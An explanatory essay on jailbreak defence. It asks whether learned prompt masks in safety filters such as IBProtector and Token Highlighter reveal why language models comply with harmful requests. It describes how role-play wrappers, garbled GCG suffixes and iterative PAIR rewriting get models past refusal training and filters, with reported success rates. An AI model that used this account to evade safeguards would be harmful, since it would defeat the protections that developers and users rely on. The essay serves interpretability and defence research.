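# Do learned prompt masks show what makes a language model comply with harmful requests?

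## Prompt masks, safety filters and the meaning of faithfulness

A prompt mask keeps some small pieces of the text that a user sends to a language model and replaces the rest with something uninformative, such as full stops. Researchers build these masks into safety filters, which protect chatbots against users who try to extract dangerous answers. Some researchers also offer the mask as an explanation, saying that the words it keeps are the ones that made the model answer.

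### Tokens, refusal and jailbreak prompts

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it is roughly four characters long. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. It writes an answer one token at a time by repeating that calculation.

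A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text. Developers therefore train it further, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) says usually involves some mixture of worked examples and human preferences between answers. Safety training is the part of this that teaches the model to refuse, or turn down, requests that break the developer's rules, such as a request for help with violence.

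Refusal is a learned tendency, and the text around a request can override it. A jailbreak prompt gets a model to answer a request that it refuses when asked plainly. The result is harmful compliance, meaning the model gives substantive help with a request that its safety training should make it refuse. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing usable doesn't count as harmful compliance.

Some jailbreak prompts contain a near-gibberish string that a computer search found by trial and error. Others are readable and put the request inside a role-play or a story. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, also list translation into rarely used languages and requests spread over several turns, and say that jailbreaks are hard to describe as a single pattern.

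Models vary greatly in how well they resist attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, although experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months apart. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

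Many developers supplement safety training with safety filters, which are separate programs that check or alter text entering or leaving the model. The target model is the model behind the filter, whose compliance we want to explain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, with a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless questions.

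### The parts of a prompt

In this invented example, a developer has trained a library assistant never to give away the ending of a novel. This rule stands in for a serious one, and the prompt below for a jailbreak prompt.

| What the model receives, in order | Part of the prompt | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A marker that opens the user's turn | Template tokens | The chat software |
| "Our book club is staging a play about a librarian who loves gossip." | Wrapper | The user |
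| "Who is the murderer in the novel?" | Request | The user |
| "Reply with the librarian's next line." | Wrapper | The user |
| A marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's | Template tokens | The chat software |

The request is the part of the prompt that asks for the forbidden thing, and the wrapper is everything else the user wrote. Suppose that the assistant refuses when it receives only the request but names the murderer when it receives the whole prompt.

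The template tokens are easy to overlook because the user never sees them. A chat is still one long sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, and the markers let the model tell one speaker from another. Without the last marker, a model may carry on writing the user's message when it should reply. These tokens also matter for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found, in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and other model families, that the clearest internal signal of a harmful conversation sits at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. A mask over the user's text alone leaves those positions out. Their wording is the same in every prompt, though, so it can't account for an answer to one prompt and a refusal of another. (Papers on jailbreaks often use "template" for a reusable wrapper, which is a different thing.)

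### Two ways to make a mask

The simplest mask over the book-club prompt is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each token to keep and a zero for each token to replace. A soft mask instead gives each token a score between 0 and 1.

A learned mask comes from an extractor, typically a small language model placed in front of the target model. The extractor learns from many prompts which tokens to keep, and can then mask any new prompt in a single pass. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBProtector, a filter that works this way. Once trained, such an extractor can work from the prompt alone, in which case it would produce the same mask for two target models even if one complied and the other refused.

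The alternative is to do a fresh calculation for each prompt, using the target model itself. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) relies on the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin with an affirmation. It fixes one such sentence, an offer to help, and calculates how sensitive the sentence's probability is to small changes in each token's embedding. That sensitivity is the token's attribution score, which is meant to measure the token's influence on a given output. The method then shrinks the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, up to a set share of the prompt. Hu and his co-authors chose shrinking over deletion because earlier work had found that deletion worsens answers to harmless questions. The method requires one extra query to the target model.

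A mask of this second kind does depend on the target model. It measures how much each token moves the model towards one stock opening sentence, which is quite different from substantive help with the request.

The most obvious use of either kind of mask is to block attacks. To do this, the mask only has to change an attack prompt enough that the target model refuses it, while harmless prompts still get good answers. Hu and colleagues also propose showing users the highlighted tokens to explain a refusal, which would clearly appeal to someone whose harmless chemistry question was blocked.

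Developers also want to find the weak spots in safety training. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for this purpose, which lets an analyst examine the components and keywords of jailbreak prompts. Kumar and Ahuja argue more broadly that as long as nobody understands why jailbreaks succeed, future models that act more autonomously may be vulnerable to them too. A wrong mask can lead developers to fix the wrong thing. If it points to "murderer", the library's developer may train the assistant on a thousand more questions about murderers and leave the gossiping librarian as effective as before.

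### Convincing and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depended on. Researchers on explanation often conflate the two. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will probably produce plausible text, but nothing in its training makes the text faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

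A driver of compliance is a part of the prompt that, if changed while the request is held fixed, changes whether the model complies. Suppose a filter marks only the word "murderer" in the book-club prompt. That word can't be a driver, because it belongs to the request. The assistant refuses the plain request, which contains the same word, so the different outcome must come from what the user added or from how the addition combines with the request. The filter's choice is immediately convincing because "murderer" points to the ending, and the assistant's one rule is about endings.

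Measurements inside real models suggest that this effect is not limited to the example. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) examines two groups of attention heads, components that carry information between token positions, in Llama-3-70B. The harmful words of the request made a median contribution near zero to both groups. The wrapper drove one group down to about −4 and left the other at about +2. This suggests that the wrapper suppresses part of the model's safety mechanism while the model still represents the harmful meaning. Kumar and Ahuja cite a similar finding by Zou and colleagues from 2023 that in 90% of successful jailbreaks the model represented the request as harmful but still answered. A model may therefore register an alarming word even when that word is not what caused it to answer.

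IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration of the highlighting method, shows that scores can differ widely from what a reader would expect. The prompt is a question about how to hurt people, followed by a garbled string. Of the 23 words and symbols scored, a garbled fragment ranks first at 10.2 and "harm" ranks last at 2.0, while most people would have ranked them the other way round. On a readable role-play prompt, scored sentence by sentence, the sentence that contains the request scores highest, much as a reader would expect.

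The surprise in the first case and the comfort in the second are not evidence about the model, because the demonstration only reports scores and doesn't remove the words to see what happens. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that a causal effect is what would change under an intervention, while most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. Explanations also depend heavily on the choices behind the method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One output can therefore have several quite different explanations, and a reader may find more than one of them convincing.

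Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its output.

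The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model, for instance by erasing the marked tokens and checking how the output changes. The scores known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency formalize this idea. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that all explanations that assign importance to parts of the input, as masks do, assume that each part contributes independently of the others, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse. The book-club prompt violates it, because the model names the murderer only when the wrapper and the request appear together. The wrapper alone asks for nothing forbidden, and the request alone gets a refusal, so there is no obviously right way to divide the credit between them.

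### Faithfulness by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to stop at the conclusion that no mask is faithful. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it loses information, and there will be some input for which it doesn't match the model's behaviour. A critic who looks long enough will find such an input for any method. These counter-examples confirm that the method is imperfect, which was predictable, without showing whether it is good enough to use.

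They propose to grade faithfulness instead. A method's grade might vary by model or task, or the method might be reliable only within one neighbourhood of similar inputs.

The second kind of grading suits jailbreaks because different attacks seem to work differently. *HARC* (2026) tracked internal signals for harmfulness and refusal while models read their prompts. A role-play attack called DAN lowered only the refusal signal, whereas CodeAttack lowered both. A mask could be a fair guide to DAN but a poor one to CodeAttack.

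Jacovi and Goldberg leave the scale for grading faithfulness as an open problem, so the maker of a filter can define "faithful enough" however it suits them. Averages are also less useful in security, because attackers choose the inputs. A good average grade over a test set offers little assurance if attackers can find the inputs with low grades and send only those. An auditor probably has to ask for a separate grade for each attack and examine the lowest ones closely.

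### The question a working filter leaves open

Some defences against jailbreaks disturb the prompt at random. SmoothLLM, for example, alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the target model's responses. According to Liu and colleagues, such defences rely on the idea that jailbreak prompts are much more sensitive to disturbance than harmless prompts. Because the altered characters are chosen at random, they aren't meant to show which parts of the prompt made the attack work.

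A mask's success as a filter doesn't necessarily show why the model complied, though its more selective choice of tokens makes that tempting to assume. Suppose a filter keeps "Who is the murderer in the novel?" and replaces everything else with full stops. The library assistant now receives something close to the plain request and refuses, so the filter works. But the tokens it kept appear in both the plain request, which the assistant refuses, and the wrapped prompt, which it answers. If the filter had removed half the wrapper and half the request, the assistant might also have refused, because the prompt no longer contained an intelligible question.

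A filter can therefore stop a harmful answer even if its mask doesn't show why the target model would have given one. If a mask blocks an attack, what further evidence would show that it identifies what made the model comply?

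## Deciding what the mask is supposed to explain

The claim that a mask shows which tokens "matter" is too vague to test. The mask might mark the harmful text, the text that led to a filter's classification, or the text that led the target model to comply. A good test of one of these claims can be useless for testing the other two.

### One prompt, three different masks

Suppose a filter in front of the library assistant blocks the book-club prompt. Role-play was common among the attacks in the filter's training data, so the filter blocks almost any prompt that mentions a play, including a harmless question about costumes. The assistant, however, still names the murderer if we remove the sentence about the play, but refuses if we remove the instruction to reply with the librarian's next line.

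| What the mask should explain | Tokens to mark | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| What in the text is harmful | "Who is the murderer in the novel?" | Compare the text with the developer's rules |
| Why the filter blocked the prompt | "staging a play" | Change the words and run the filter again |
| Why the assistant complied | "Reply with the librarian's next line." | Keep the request, change the other words and run the assistant again |

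These masks have no token in common. The mask of the harmful text is the easiest to score, because a careful reader can mark that text without running any model, so it is tempting to use it in place of the others. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) illustrates the problem in a study of false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless prompt. It compares three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and reports accuracies of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.71 in identifying the tokens that induced a refusal. But the tokens counted as correct were words that annotators had marked as sensitive, so the figures measure how often a method agrees with people about which words look alarming. If Llama had refused because of an innocuous word, a method that correctly identified that word would have scored lower for it.

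Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgement to test whether an explanation is faithful. Their objection also applies to answer keys, because an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Harmful compliance is a mistake by the developer's standards, so people's ideas about what the model should have relied on are an especially poor guide to what it did rely on.

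The tokens a filter keeps may not even explain the filter's own output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a system in which a selector picks words from a film review and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. The reviewer liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was short. In training, the selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and negative reviews. It has also learned to choose the words people would highlight, and people avoid highlighting "Iran". It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the predictor classifies the review as negative. The predictor received only that word, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have reversed the outcome. A filter with an extractor in front of a target model has the same two-part design.

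Harmfulness and refusal can also vary separately inside the target model, as they did under the DAN attack. *HARC* links this to layers in which the internal directions for the two concepts diverge, so that an input can activate one without the other. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports contrary evidence, since successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the internal signal for harmfulness in most of the models it examines. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B, and the jailbreaks that lowered the signal most weren't the ones that succeeded most often. But even if every jailbreak worked by making the request register as harmless, an auditor would still have to find out which part of the wrapper had that effect.

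### Choosing the contrast

Someone who asks why an event happened usually has an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. In the paper's example, a company hires a candidate, and the candidate's application is one of the causes. The application doesn't explain why the company hired the candidate rather than rejecting them, because a rejection would have depended on it too. If the foil is hiring a rival with the same degree, the degree doesn't explain the choice either.

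Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show that the marked words in a language model's input change in the same way. GPT-2 reads "Can you stop the dog from" and predicts "barking". Attribution without a foil usually gives the top score to the nearest word, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the important word is "dog". When it is "walking", the important word is "stop". One of their methods erases each token in turn and calculates

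score of token i = (q(fact, full text) − q(fact, text without i)) − (q(foil, full text) − q(foil, text without i)),

where q is the model's output for the fact or the foil. A high score means that erasing the token makes the fact less likely relative to the foil.

Yin and Neubig checked their methods on sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. Contrastive scores generally matched the grammar better than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. This test again compares the scores with what people expect, and a model could get the grammar right in some other way. But the results do show that the choice of foil changes the scores.

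One question about the book-club prompt is why the assistant gave this harmful answer instead of a harmless one. The natural comparison keeps the wrapper but replaces the request with "Who wrote the novel?", which the assistant answers harmlessly, so the difference lies in the request. Another question is why the assistant complied with the original request instead of refusing it. The comparison is then the same request without the wrapper, which the assistant refuses, so the difference lies in the wrapper.

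Only the question of why a model complies rather than refuses is about what drives compliance. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites, requires a fact and a foil to have largely similar histories, so that their differences stand out. The refused prompt and the answered prompt contain the same request and go to the same model, with the same safety training. Kumar and Ahuja likewise pair each successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused.

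Deleting the request always stops the harmful output, whatever the wrapper, and would do so even in a model with no safety training. The result therefore can't show what got past the safety training.

One could fairly object that the request is obviously one of the causes. Some philosophers hold that a plain "why did this happen?" makes no implicit comparison and is answered by an unbroken causal chain, and the request belongs in that chain. The request may also matter for other comparisons. Kumar and Ahuja point out that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. Explaining that difference requires looking at the requests.

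Some attacks have no separate wrapper, because the attacker translates or encodes the request itself. To test whether the wording makes the model comply, the auditor has to vary it while keeping the meaning of the request fixed. Someone then has to judge whether two versions ask for the same thing, which is harder than checking that a sentence hasn't changed.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

With the request fixed, a part of the wrapper is necessary for compliance if changing that part alone makes the model refuse. It is sufficient if the model complies whenever that part accompanies the request, whatever the rest of the wrapper contains. The two properties can come apart completely, as they do for these two invented assistants:

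| Wrapper sent with the request | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only the sentence about the play | Names the murderer | Refuses |
| Only the instruction about the next line | Names the murderer | Refuses |
| Both sentences | Names the murderer | Names the murderer |

Assistant A is a case of redundancy. Either sentence alone makes it comply, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If an auditor starts with the full prompt and removes either sentence alone, the assistant still complies, and the whole wrapper looks irrelevant. Assistant B is a case of conjunction. It complies only when both sentences are present, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either one causes a refusal, but an auditor who starts with the plain request and adds either sentence alone will see no effect.

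A mask that marks both sentences is defensible for both assistants, but it doesn't show how they differ. Assistant B's developer could block this prompt by training against either sentence, while Assistant A's developer would have to deal with both. A method that looks for the shortest sufficient wrapper would mark only one sentence for Assistant A, and the choice of sentence might be arbitrary.

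Researchers met the same confusion earlier in hate-speech detection. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, argue that a single importance score is ambiguous, because "important" can mean either property. Take a classifier that labels "I hate women" as hate speech. The word "women" should be highly necessary, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but it shouldn't be sufficient, since merely mentioning women isn't hateful. They define both as probabilities over texts similar to the original:

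- Necessity is the probability that the label disappears when someone replaces the word, among texts that contain the word and receive the label.
- Sufficiency is the probability that the label appears when someone inserts the word, among texts that lack both the word and the label.

Balkır and her co-authors trained two classifiers on each of three datasets, one with labels for hate speech and one with labels for abuse in general. They then took openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims from the HateCheck test suite. To estimate a word's necessity, they blanked out sets of words that included it and had a language model fill the gaps. To estimate its sufficiency, they left the word in place and blanked out others. They made about 100 such variations for each word.

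The gap-filling model was trained only on neutral text. Otherwise it might have written new insults around the word "Muslims", and the hatred in those insults would have been wrongly attributed to the word itself.

Two of the classifiers show what a single score can miss. SHAP, a common attribution method, rated the word "Muslims" almost equally important for both:

| Classifier | SHAP score | Necessity | Sufficiency | Share of neutral or positive sentences about the group that it flagged |
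|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta2018-abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson2017-abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The word alone was often enough for the Founta classifier to flag a sentence, which fits its tendency to flag innocent sentences about Muslims. It also had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, and it flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects such as cauliflower, while the classifier with the highest necessity scores flagged none of them.

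The pattern has exceptions. Of the two classifiers trained on a dataset called Vidgen2021, the one with the higher sufficiency score for "women" flagged slightly fewer innocent sentences, 36% compared with 42%. The sample is also small, with only six classifiers and two groups, and a classifier that chooses between two labels is much simpler than a chatbot. Still, the distinction between necessity and sufficiency applies to jailbreaks too. The murder question is necessary for the spoiler, much as "women" is for the hate speech, but it isn't sufficient, because the assistant refuses the plain question. A high importance score for "murderer" could therefore reflect only that the question is necessary.

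### Which side of the mask holds the drivers?

IBProtector, a filter that replaces unselected tokens with full stops, keeps the tokens that the target model needs in order to refuse a harmful request. Liu and colleagues explain that when a malicious prompt arrives, the filter highlights tokens that are likely to be unsafe so that the target model can recognise them. They describe the masked tokens as the most useless information. The cause of compliance is therefore probably not among the tokens that the filter keeps, although people naturally look for it there.

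The published example is a request for guidance on hurting people, followed by a garbled string. The filter kept most of the request and replaced much of the string with full stops. The target model answered the original prompt but refused the masked one. Both prompts contained the kept tokens, so the difference must come from the loss of the replaced tokens or from the full stops.

Liu and colleagues' argument for the method supports the same conclusion. They object to random disturbance because it may miss the tokens that trigger a jailbreak, which implies that a better filter should disturb those tokens. The triggers would then be among the supposedly useless information.

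Liu and colleagues offer the highlighted phrases as an explanation of harmful information, and for that purpose it makes sense to look at the part of the prompt the mask keeps. Their transfer experiment supports this reading, because an extractor they trained with Vicuna-13B also reduced attacks on models outside its training, including GPT-4. A mask that helps many models recognise the same harmful request is useful, but it is unlikely to show why one particular model complied.

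The dropped tokens aren't an exact list of what makes the model comply, either. In the published example, the filter also replaced a few words of the request and left some fragments of the garbled string in place. If the string worked only as a whole, the mask kept some of its necessary parts and dropped others. An auditor can investigate by restoring the dropped wrapper tokens a few at a time and recording when the model starts complying again.

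Token Highlighter does the opposite by weakening the tokens it marks, so any drivers of compliance it finds should be among those tokens. Anyone comparing the two methods must first establish what a mark means in each.

### Faithful to which change?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition of faithfulness that makes these choices explicit. They define it relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. An intervention here is a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal state. A set of attribution scores is faithful if it meets two conditions:

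- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training covered the kind of altered input or state that the interventions produce.

They write agreement as |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the model's output after the intervention, Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores, and ξ is the tolerance.

Under this definition, a mask can be called faithful only for a named model and kind of change. The same mask might predict the effect of rewriting a sentence but not of deleting it. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, explain one reason deletion can mislead. Suppose the library assistant gives away the ending when the librarian in the play "loves" gossip and refuses when the librarian "hates" it. Deleting the verb turns both prompts into the same text, which can get only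 one response. The deletion will therefore seem to have no effect on one of the prompts, although the verb decided the outcome in both. Ge and colleagues propose replacing the marked word with alternatives and checking whether the output changes.

Validity is hard to achieve. Madsen and colleagues try to achieve it by training their model, Steerling-8B, on text with masked positions, so that missing words are a normal part of its input. Ordinary chat models are probably trained on few prompts in which full stops replace half the words, and Liu and colleagues accept that their replacements may be unlike anything another target model was trained on. An outside auditor usually can't inspect that training, and may do better with fluent replacement sentences that look like normal prompts.

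The definition leaves the tolerance and the interventions to whoever applies it. With a wide enough tolerance and a narrow enough set of changes, almost any mask would pass, so an auditor should fix both before running the test. A mask of ones and zeros also doesn't predict how large an effect will be. The auditor has to add that prediction, along with a rule for scoring compliance and a decision about whether the claim concerns necessity or sufficiency. A testable claim of necessity then fits into one sentence:

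*For this model and these jailbreak prompts, with each request unchanged, replacing the marked wrapper tokens by this method turns harmful compliance into refusal in at least x% of cases, while replacing the same number of unmarked wrapper tokens does so in at most y%.*

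## Reading the training objective of a learned mask

Researchers train the extractor that produces a learned mask to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the results are from what the researchers want. An auditor can read the loss formula before running any tests and work out which masks would get a low loss. If a mask can get a low loss without marking what made the model comply, a low loss is no evidence that the mask marks it.

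IBProtector is a good filter to study because Liu and colleagues, who presented it at NeurIPS 2024, published every term of its training objective. They trained it to protect two models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-2-7B. Both date from 2023, so the reported success rates are weak evidence of how well the filter would protect a current model. The training objective is less dated, and a defence from May 2026 reuses much of it.

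### The information bottleneck

The "IB" in the filter's name stands for information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed around 2000. According to *JailMeter* (2026), which applies the principle to the answers of jailbroken models, a task calls for a minimal yet sufficient representation of the input. Such a representation keeps what the task needs and discards as much else as possible.

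The formal version uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. If X is the prompt, X_sub the shortened prompt and Y the "expected response", Liu and colleagues look for the X_sub that minimises

α · I(X; X_sub) − I(Y; X_sub).

The first term is small when the shortened prompt reveals little about the original, and the second is large when the shortened prompt predicts Y well. The constant α sets the trade-off between the two.

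The choice of Y determines which parts of the prompt a good X_sub keeps. In the book-club example, the assistant names the murderer only if the prompt includes the instruction to reply with the librarian's next line. If Y is the spoiler that the assistant actually gave, a good X_sub has to keep both that instruction and the request, since the assistant doesn't produce the spoiler without them. If Y is a refusal, a good X_sub keeps "Who is the murderer in the novel?" and drops the instruction.

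Liu and colleagues pair every training prompt with an expected response, Y. For attack prompts, Y is a refusal, which they call a denial statement when they discuss their main example. Training therefore rewards masks that restore refusal. To make the bottleneck explain compliance, one would have to use the model's actual harmful answer as Y, and that would make a useless filter.

### From prompt to masked prompt

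In training, each prompt goes through four steps:

1. A small language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, reads the prompt. An extra layer turns its output into a score π_t between 0 and 1 for each token t.
2. The filter draws a value M_t for each token, which is 1 (keep) with probability π_t and 0 (replace) otherwise. This is called Bernoulli sampling and amounts to flipping a weighted coin for every token.
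3. The filter builds the masked prompt X̃ = M · X + (1 − M) · μ, where μ is a full stop.
4. The target model, which doesn't change during training, receives X̃. The training program calculates the loss and adjusts the extractor to reduce it.

The adjustment in the last step relies on gradients, which measure how a small change at each position would affect the loss. Liu and colleagues replace tokens instead of deleting them so that every position still has a gradient. Coin flips have no gradient, so the researchers use an approximation that treats the mask as if it changed smoothly with the scores.

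The randomness in this procedure matters to anyone who reads the mask as an explanation. In the published algorithm, the filter still decides randomly whether to keep each token after training, when it handles a real prompt. A token with a score of 0.5 can therefore be kept in one run and removed in the next, even though the prompt and the target model are the same.

Each score also depends only on the tokens up to that point. In the book-club prompt, the sentence about the play comes before the request, so it gets the same scores whether the user goes on to ask about the murderer or about costumes. But a wrapper can only drive harmful compliance if there is a harmful request, and the extractor scores the wrapper before processing the request.

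### The informativeness loss

The full loss is

L = L_info + α(L_M + λ · L_con),

where L_info stands in for the second term of the bottleneck, L_M for the first, and L_con is an addition that encourages unbroken spans. The default settings are α = 0.5 and λ = 1.

The informativeness loss has two parts:

L_info = − Σ log p(Y_t | X̃, Y_<t) + Σ KL[f(X̃, Y_<t) ‖ f(X, Y_<t)].

The sums run over the tokens of the expected response, and Y_<t means the response up to token t. The first part is low when the target model, given the masked prompt, assigns a high probability to each token of the expected response. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is low when the target model makes the same predictions from the masked prompt as from the original. Liu and colleagues added this part because simpler versions had done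 badly on normal questions and had "signaling" issues, in which the mask itself can reveal the answer.

For a trivia question, the two parts of the objective agree, because the original prompt already gets the right answer. For an attack prompt they conflict, because the original prompt makes the model likely to comply and the KL part penalises a mask for changing that. The conflict is probably sharpest in the opening words. Once a reply has begun with an apology, a refusal is the natural continuation even under a jailbreak prompt, so the predictions with and without the mask become similar again.

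Even the part of the loss that uses the target model rewards a mask that changes the prompt enough to make a refusal likely while changing as little else as possible. The mask can do this without removing everything that drives compliance.

### A compactness loss that doesn't reward small masks

The compactness loss compares each score with a setting r, which is 0.5 by default:

L_M = Σ [π_t log(π_t / r) + (1 − π_t) log((1 − π_t) / (1 − r))].

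| Score of a token | Its cost when r = 0.5, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.69 |

(A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The penalty is the same for confidently keeping a token as for confidently dropping it, so in a 100-token prompt, a mask that confidently keeps one token and drops the rest gets the same penalty as one that keeps 99 and drops one. At the default setting, the loss rewards undecided scores, which keep about half the tokens, rather than short masks.

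The size of a mask therefore reflects r at least as much as it reflects the number of drivers. Liu and colleagues report that masks become sparser when they lower r. They also warn that a low r can make the prompt look meaningless to the target model, which then outputs an apology that the question is unclear.

We can combine the compactness and informativeness losses to see what an individual score would mean under ideal conditions. Suppose the extractor could choose every score freely for each prompt, and ignore the continuity loss. Let G be the average amount by which keeping a token, instead of replacing it, reduces L_info. The total loss is then lowest when

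log(π / (1 − π)) = log(r / (1 − r)) + G / α.

With the default settings this becomes π = 1 / (1 + e^(−2G)).

| Effect of keeping the token | Best score |
|---|---|
| Reduces L_info by 1 nat | 0.88 |
| None | 0.50 |
| Increases L_info by 1 nat | 0.12 |

This is the best case I know how to make for IBProtector as an explanation, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

A score far below 0.5 would indicate that the token makes refusal less likely, which nearly meets the definition of a driver. But the filter outputs only the mask, not the scores. The coin flips drop about half of the tokens that make no difference, so the full stops replace harmless filler as well as possible drivers. An auditor should ask for the scores and examine the lowest first.

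The real extractor is also tightly limited in the masks it can produce. Liu and colleagues trained only its last layers, on 1,200 prompts, so its score for a new prompt is a prediction from the text that nobody checks against the target model.

### Unbroken spans

The continuity loss is the average difference between neighbouring scores:

L_con = (1/T) Σ |π_(t+1) − π_t|,

where T is the number of tokens. In a 20-token prompt with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, one unbroken block in the middle costs 0.08, while strict alternation costs 0.76.

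Spans are easier to read than scattered fragments, but the parts of a prompt that cause compliance don't have to be next to each other. In the book-club prompt, the request sits between the two wrapper sentences. If the assistant complies only when both sentences are present, a smooth mask can't treat them alike without treating the request the same way.

The practical effect is probably small. The continuity loss can't exceed 1, while the compactness loss is summed over tokens and so grows with the length of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that changing λ made no significant difference to the defence, and their published masks have many gaps.

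### Training data and results

Liu and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and turned them into attack prompts with two methods. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request as readable text until the target model answers. GCG searches for a garbled string to add to the request. They used 400 prompts from each method for training and 120 for testing, and added 400 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset as harmless examples. Training took 15 to 25 minutes.

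| Target model | Attack | Success without a filter | With IBProtector | With Semantic Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | PAIR | 87.5% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 82.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | PAIR | 67.5% | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GCG | 27.5% | 0.8% | 10.0% |

Attack success was judged mainly by checking the answer for a list of refusal phrases. The share of quiz questions answered fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.5% for Vicuna and from 98.7% to 97.0% for LLaMA-2.

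These reductions are large and have little downside, but they can't settle what the mask explains, because a defence can evidently reach such figures without pointing to any part of the prompt. As Liu and colleagues ran it, Semantic Smooth (the last column) has a large language model summarise the prompt and marks no tokens. On Vicuna it matched IBProtector against GCG and came within one prompt of it against PAIR. IBProtector may well be the better filter, since it did much better on LLaMA-2.

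Liu and colleagues also let PAIR keep rewriting its prompts against the filter for up to 20 rounds. PAIR succeeded on 52% of 50 requests to Vicuna, compared with 92% without the filter. A mask that reliably removed whatever made Vicuna comply should have blocked more of the reworded prompts.

The training data may be part of the reason. All 800 attack prompts were paired with a refusal, and all 400 quiz questions with an answer. PAIR prompts often contain role-play, which is rare in quiz questions. The extractor was therefore trained on many examples of role-play paired with refusal and few or none of innocent role-play, so it had little opportunity to learn which role-plays matter.

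### Why does the mask work for other models?

The filter also lowered the success rate of prompts from three attack methods that weren't used in its training, from 88.6% to 18.9% on Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on LLaMA-2. The extractor trained with Vicuna-13B also protected GPT-4, Mistral-7B and ChatGPT.

One explanation is that different models comply for the same reasons. Developers train them on similar text and similar examples of refusal, so a wrapper that exploits a gap in one may exploit it in another. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models share weaknesses, though very unevenly. It tested GCG prompts from open models on two closed ones, and the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4.

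The other explanation is that the mask describes the text, not any particular model. Liu and colleagues conclude something close to this. The mask leaves the alarming words visible, and any model with reasonable safety training then refuses. Its scores are the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they can't explain why an attack works on one and fails on the other.

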